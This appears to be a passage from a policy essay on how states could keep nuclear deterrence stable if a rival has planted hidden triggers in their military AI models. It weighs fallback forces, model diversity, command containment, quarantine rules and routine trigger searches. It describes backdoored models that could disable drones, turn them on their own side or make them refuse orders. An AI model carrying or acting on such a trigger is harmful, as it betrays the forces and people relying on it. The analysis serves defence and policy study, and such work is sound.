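Nuclear forces deter by threatening punishment, so they don't have to win battles. A 1990s missile destroys a city as thoroughly as a new one. AI could still weaken an old nuclear force by helping a rival find it, since software that combines data from many sensors makes mobile launchers easier to track. Submarines are therefore the safest fallback, at least while the sea remains hard to search.

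Conventional forces deter mainly by convincing an attacker that it would fail, and an older fallback force may not be strong enough to do that. Suppose a state's AI-run air force stops working, its older aircraft are losing, and its only other reliable weapons are nuclear. Its leaders would be in NATO's position during much of the Cold War, when planners expected to need nuclear weapons because they thought Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe. A purely nuclear fallback therefore relieves the pressure to fire early in a crisis but may add pressure to fire later, in a losing war. A conventional fallback of mines, artillery and short-range anti-aircraft missiles would reduce that later pressure. These weapons can slow an invasion without AI and are of little use for starting one.

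### Different models in different units

If one model runs the whole force, a single trigger can affect all of it. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call reliance on shared models "algorithmic monoculture" and worry that it removes the variety of judgement that lets people notice what a shared model has missed.

To illustrate what model diversity can do, suppose any one model has a 20% chance of carrying a trigger, and an army either runs one model everywhere or divides its units equally among four.

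| Chance that a trigger reaches | One model | Four unrelated models | Four models, half of the risk from a shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of the force | 20% | 59% | 44% |
| At least three quarters | 20% | 2.7% | 10% |
| All of it | 20% | 0.2% | 10% |

On average, a fifth of the force carries a trigger in every column. Diversity makes a small loss more likely but a total loss very unlikely, and fear of total loss creates use-or-lose pressure. Diversity also makes the attack harder, because a rival has to plant four triggers and keep them all hidden.

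The last column shows how easily this protection can disappear. Even four separate contractors may adapt the same open model or train on the same poisoned web pages. Software written separately can also share weaknesses that nobody planted. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. An army that wants real diversity has to check where each model and its training data came from, and suppliers may be unwilling to reveal this.

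Diversity works less well when a trigger turns drones against their own side instead of disabling them. If a quarter of the drones are disabled, the rest can fight on, but if that quarter attacks, the army has a battle inside its own lines. Using four models instead of one also raises, from 20% to 59%, the chance that at least some drones will turn. More generally, Help Net Security argues that several models working together can amplify one another's errors and cause failures to spread. An army can limit this by giving the models separate tasks, but it then loses the close coordination that makes AI forces attractive. It also has to test, maintain and train crews for four systems instead of one.

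### Limits on what one command node controls

A rival can also compromise a whole force through the point from which it takes orders. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, notes that people in human armies can limit the damage of a bad order. Officers and soldiers normally obey, but they can question a reckless order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. Drones do none of this. In air forces' plans for "loyal wingmen", one crewed aircraft directs several drones. In future, a lead drone could take a broad order, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and divide the work among a swarm. Each time a machine replaces a person in the chain of command, fewer nodes (the people or machines that pass orders down) control a decisive share of the force.

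Torges proposes borrowing three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command, and they help against triggers to very different degrees.

Integrity of command means that forces act only on orders they have cryptographically verified as genuine. This would block a trigger that the enemy sends by radio in a false message, but not one that reaches the model through a camera or in a genuine order.

Containment means limiting how much of the force any one node can reach and ensuring that the nodes don't share a weakness. A state might decide that no command post, human or machine, may direct more than a tenth of its interceptors. This lowers the trigger holder's expected gain and the victim's fear of losing everything at once. But if every post runs the same model, one signal could still affect them all, so the limit has to apply to each model as well as each post. Containment also makes it harder to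 concentrate hundreds of drones on one target, so commanders may drop it in wartime.

Soundness of command means checking the orders themselves, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting lower levels refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. This lowers the pressure to strike first, because a frightened leader cannot act alone. The cabinet that overruled its head of state in the crisis game provided this kind of check. The drawback is that each additional consent is another way for retaliation to fail. The power to refuse should stay with people, especially in a state that suspects its forces are compromised, because a planted trigger could make drones refuse every order, and from outside this would look like the safeguard working.

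Torges expects commanders to accept integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which constrains them. If so, armed forces will tend to protect themselves against an enemy's trigger but neglect protection against their own leaders' reaction to one.

### Central or dispersed, separate or entangled

The shape of the whole network also matters. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) uses network theory to predict which kind of nuclear use each shape makes more likely. A network with many small nodes and many paths between them, such as the internet, can lose many nodes at random and still work. A network that depends on a few large hubs fails after far fewer losses, but it is faster and easier to control. Schneider's predictions also depend on whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network.

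| | A few large hubs with few links | Many small nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional networks entangled | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional networks separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Deliberate use is most likely when the nuclear network is separate from conventional forces and depends on a central hub, because the attacker can be confident that it has found the network and can disable it for a long time with one attack. This pressure falls mainly on the state with access to its rival's network. If nuclear and conventional forces share a hub, an attack meant for the conventional forces can look like the start of a nuclear attack. If they instead share many small nodes, attackers and defenders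 are both less sure what a failure means, and an operator on high alert may make a fatal mistake.

Schneider does not test these hypotheses in the article. The crisis game fits the prediction about deliberate use, since every team that used nuclear weapons could attack the enemy's command system. It provides no evidence about the other cells.

To apply the scheme to AI forces, planners need to count nodes differently. A thousand drones that all run the same model count as a single hub, because one trigger can affect them all, even if their separate radio links make them look dispersed on a network diagram. An air force could spend heavily on moving from the left of the table to the right and remain just as vulnerable to a trigger.

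A fallback force is cut off from the AI network to keep it separate. But if it then depends on a single transmitter or command bunker, it falls into the scheme's cell with the highest chance of deliberate attack. It therefore needs several ways to receive an order, even if each is slow.

Schneider thinks attacks on the data leaders rely on are more likely and more dangerous than attacks that shut down a facility. Dispersing sensors helps little if one central system processes their data, because a small manipulation there can make operators distrust everything. She recommends either several overlapping centres, which is the safest and most expensive choice, or strong protection for a few, which is cheaper but depends on the defenders being better than the attackers. Strong protection is weaker still against triggers, because the model may already be compromised when it arrives.

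### Riding out an attack

A state with a working fallback force can adopt a doctrine of riding out an attack, absorbing it before deciding whether and how to retaliate. This removes most of the danger of a false warning, since the state launches no missiles until enemy warheads have landed. It also gives leaders time to deliberate, in some scenarios days or weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

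Riding out an attack requires weapons and a communications link that survive it, and a person with authority at the end of that link. None of these can depend on the suspect AI, because the trigger would then take effect while the state was waiting. A government that promised to ride out an attack but lacked these things would probably break the promise in its first serious crisis.

Kier and colleagues propose a halfway position for Russia and the United States, called deciding under attack. The president would still order a response while the missiles were in the air, but could have the forces wait to carry it out until the warheads had detonated. This leaves time to recall the order if the warning is false. They accept that the country could lose some of its retaliatory force during the delay, and think this "a price worth paying" for a lower chance of war. The argument is strong for these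 two countries because the loss would fall mainly on missiles in silos. In 2021 the United States kept about 400 warheads in silos and more than twice as many on submarines, while Russia had many of its own on mobile launchers.

The experts who advised Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer disagreed about a similar idea, in which the order would take effect after a set time, such as ten hours. Supporters thought it would strengthen deterrence as well as allow for error. Critics feared that a president would give a delayed order too easily, that reversing it might be technically difficult, or that news of it would leak and provoke an attack. They also asked who would be responsible if the president died during the delay.

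When a state's AI may be compromised, the most serious objection is that the order is hard to reverse. If the forces fire unless someone cancels, a trigger that cuts communications turns a false alarm into a war. It is safer for the order to lapse unless someone confirms, after the expected time of impact, that nuclear weapons have exploded. A trigger could then block a justified retaliation, the risk the fallback force exists to reduce, but it could not start a war by blocking a message.

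A government can go further and publicly rule out launch on warning. That would reduce the rival's fear of an accidental launch, a fear that can itself prompt an attack. As critics usually point out, leaders could reverse such a promise in minutes and nobody could verify it. But much of the benefit comes at home, because officers who have no procedure for a ten-minute decision are less likely to attempt one. Physically taking missiles off alert would be more convincing. Kier and colleagues note that General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, supported this, but they thought it highly unlikely in the political climate of 2022. It could also backfire, since a state that put its missiles back on alert during a crisis would seem to be preparing to fire them.

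### Quarantine before any change of alert

Leaders who find signs of a trigger have to judge whether their AI is compromised and whether to expect an attack. A frightened government may assume that a compromised AI means an attack is coming. In the earlier calculation, suspicion of compromise increased the pressure for early use mainly by raising the estimated chance of attack. A rule agreed in peacetime could require leaders to judge the two questions separately. No government appears to have published such a rule for AI, but its outline is fairly clear.

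When engineers find credible evidence of a trigger, the units that run the model stop acting on its output. Crews do the task manually where they can and otherwise pass it to the fallback force. Engineers study a copy of the model by running it on recorded data, away from live weapons. For a fixed period, perhaps three days, nuclear forces stay at their existing alert level unless evidence that did not pass through the suspect model indicates an attack.

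A 1980 incident shows why the suspect system has to come off the live network. That June, a faulty computer chip made American warning systems show incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers left the same equipment in service to reproduce the fault, and three days later it raised a second false alarm and crews started their engines again.

Quarantine lowers the pressure to strike first and to launch on warning, but it has a serious drawback because an air-defence network without its AI may miss aircraft it would otherwise have shot down. If the AI has been turned against the state, however, continuing to use it could be worse than having no defence at all. The quarantine rule should therefore be stricter for systems that can fire without a human order.

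A rival could also exploit the rule by faking a compromise. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that a false claim to have planted malware could undermine confidence in a weapon if the claim were credible. If a state is known to ground its drones on any suspicion, a rival can ground them with a forged document. One defence is to match the response to the evidence. An unconfirmed report would lead only to human checks on each output, and the state would fully quarantine a model only after engineers had reproduced the bad behaviour. But engineers cannot always reproduce the effect of a real trigger, so a high standard of proof would leave some compromised models in use. Using several different models makes this trade-off easier, because the state can fully quarantine one and keep using the others.

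A freeze on alert levels could keep mobile missiles at their bases, where they are easy targets. The rule could allow movements that make forces harder to hit without making them readier to fire, though a rival may not see the difference. Acton's account suggests that the rival could misread the quarantine in the same way. A message saying that software work is under way and that nuclear alert levels have not changed might help. Moscow and Washington set up channels for such notices about cyber incidents in 2013, but Kier and colleagues report that cooperation stopped after the Crimea crisis of 2014.

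### Advance orders for a confirmed nuclear attack

Some states will still want to delegate because they fear an enemy could kill their leaders. The earlier calculation favoured orders that go to few commanders and take effect only in a crisis. The safest orders also allow only retaliation after a confirmed nuclear attack.

Confirmation has to rest on evidence that the suspect AI did not handle. A crew can detect an explosion with simple instruments, as Perimeter did, and listen for ordinary broadcasts. British submarine commanders reportedly check whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air before they open the prime minister's letter. Neither loss of contact with the capital nor the discovery of a trigger should ever count as confirmation by itself.

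Under narrow orders, a rival could disable the command system without a nuclear explosion and then make demands, and no local commander would have authority to respond. But the leaders would still be alive, so the state would have time to restore a link, by courier if necessary. Wider orders would give local commanders that authority, but Schneider warns that once a state has raised its alert and delegated authority, even a cyberattack that does minor damage to a weapon or a command post might cause an accidental launch.

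### Reviews and searches in peacetime

Quarantine rules and fallback forces work only if somebody has checked them before a crisis. Regular, independent fail-safe reviews can do this. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, led one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence law for 2022. These reviews are largely secret, but some evidence suggests that such work finds real problems. Blair wrote that a Pentagon review in the 1990s found that hackers might have been able to break into the Navy's radio network and send a false launch order to missile submarines. The Navy then changed how crews checked their orders.

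In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgement was central. NTI doubts that any of these assumptions holds for AI. The people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand the models.

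For a state worried about triggers, the most useful product of a review might be an inventory showing which model runs in which system, who supplied it and what happens when it is off. Without one, officials who found a trigger during a crisis would not know how much of the force to quarantine. Rival spies would also want the inventory, because it shows where one trigger would do the most harm. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends purchasing standards for reliability and for how well operators can monitor a model, which would make later reviews easier. A government that treated a favorable review as proof that its models were clean would be less prepared for a crisis than one that remained doubtful.

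Searches for triggers need a timetable for a different reason. As the previous section showed, a rival that notices a sudden search may use its trigger before losing it. A rival learns less from seeing a search if searches are routine. Suppose a government has a 2% chance each week of developing a real suspicion and starting a search. If it never searches at other times, a rival that sees a search knows the suspicion is real. If it also runs routine searches in one week out of four, a rival that sees a search should put the chance of real suspicion at only about 8%.

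Routine searches hide much less in a crisis. If the chance of real suspicion that week is 30%, a rival that sees a search on the same timetable can be 63% sure the suspicion is real. Only continuous searching gives nothing away, whether or not there is a crisis. An army could do this by always keeping a small share of units out of service for testing and not testing more when tension rises. A 2017 American law sets a partial precedent by calling for the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess every year how well the nuclear command system resists cyberattack.

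Anything that shortens a trigger's life, including constant searching, still gives a rival reason to use it in a smaller dispute. Periodically replacing models with new ones from unrelated suppliers would also remove triggers that a scan misses. The army should vary the replacement dates so that the rival cannot plan around them.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Pressure it lowers | Main cost | How it could backfire |
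|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback force | Use-or-lose, launch on warning, the holder's hope of an easy win | Extra equipment and regular practice by hand | A small one is an obvious target; a purely nuclear one may bring nuclear use closer in a losing war |
| Different models | Fear of losing everything at once | Testing and training for several systems | Shared origins make the diversity false; some units are more likely to turn |
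| Containment | The holder's expected gain | Slower and smaller combined attacks | Gives false comfort if every node runs the same model |
| More than one party to commit the force | First strike by a frightened leader | Slower decisions | Retaliation has more ways to fail |
| Riding out an attack | Launch on warning | Loss of exposed weapons | Leaders abandon it under pressure if the fallback is weak |
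| Quarantine rule | First strike and launch on warning after a discovery | Weaker defences during the search | A rival can ground the force with a false claim |
| Narrow advance orders | Fear of losing the leadership | More people able to fire | Mistaken or unauthorised launch |
| Fail-safe reviews | Surprise discoveries during a crisis | Money, scarce experts, access to secrets | False reassurance, or a leaked map of weak points |
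| Scheduled searches | The holder's fear of a sudden hunt | Some units always out of service | The holder uses its trigger in a smaller dispute |

The fallback force is the first priority because quarantine, narrow delegation and riding out an attack all depend on it. The inventory is probably the best value for money, since it needs no new weapons. A state that could afford only these two would still be much better placed than one that adopted every doctrine in the table but ran a single model throughout its forces.

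### States that cannot afford to wait

The main objection to these measures is that they suit rich countries with submarines. A small arsenal in known locations may not survive a first strike, and the state's leaders may think that waiting means surrender. Schneider writes that a new nuclear state like North Korea would need little prompting to use its weapons pre-emptively if it came to doubt its control over them. Suppose a state has 60 warheads, and an attack combined with triggering the compromise would stop 95% of them. Missile defences might stop the remaining three.

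Firing early doesn't save a state that faces a much stronger rival. Attacking brings the destruction its leaders fear, so it makes sense only if they are nearly certain that the rival will attack anyway. This offers little reassurance in a crisis, when leaders may feel that certainty without good reason.

A small arsenal can do without AI more easily than a large one. A few dozen launchers don't need a neural network to assign their targets, and their crews can work from written orders and buried telephone lines. A small force is vulnerable mainly because an enemy can find it, and tunnels, decoys and mobile launchers make it harder to find. A government with little money should spend it on hiding its weapons and keeping them simple before it buys AI to speed them up. But a small state that wants to fire on warning will see speed as essential, so it may add AI to its warning system.

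Small states without nuclear weapons have a harder problem. They may buy drones from one foreign supplier and have no way to check the model inside. They can't run four models, and an older force might lose to a neighbour with working AI. Their choice between acting early and waiting depends heavily on allies and on whether they have enough territory to survive the first days of a war.

Stronger states could reduce the pressure for early use by leaving their rivals' nuclear command systems alone. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend international norms against cyber operations on these systems, but admit that compliance would be difficult to verify. Kier and colleagues suggest a more modest step, in which the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would promise that only a head of state or government could authorise such an operation. The five do not include North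 Korea, India, Pakistan or Israel. Kier and colleagues do not propose a ban because a state certain of an imminent nuclear attack would be unlikely to give up a way to prevent it.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also warn that a state can increase instability by securing its own systems while its rivals cannot secure theirs. A weak state has even more to fear if its opponent has trustworthy AI and a safe fallback force. Danzig wanted the United States to talk to Russia and China about the uncertainty that computers bring to nuclear command. American officials went further in the early 1960s, when they deliberately let the Soviet Union learn about the coded locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, because they preferred an enemy that could not fire by accident. Methods for finding hidden triggers in AI are harder to share than lock designs, which still work when everyone knows them, because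 a rival can study a published scanner to learn how to hide its next trigger.
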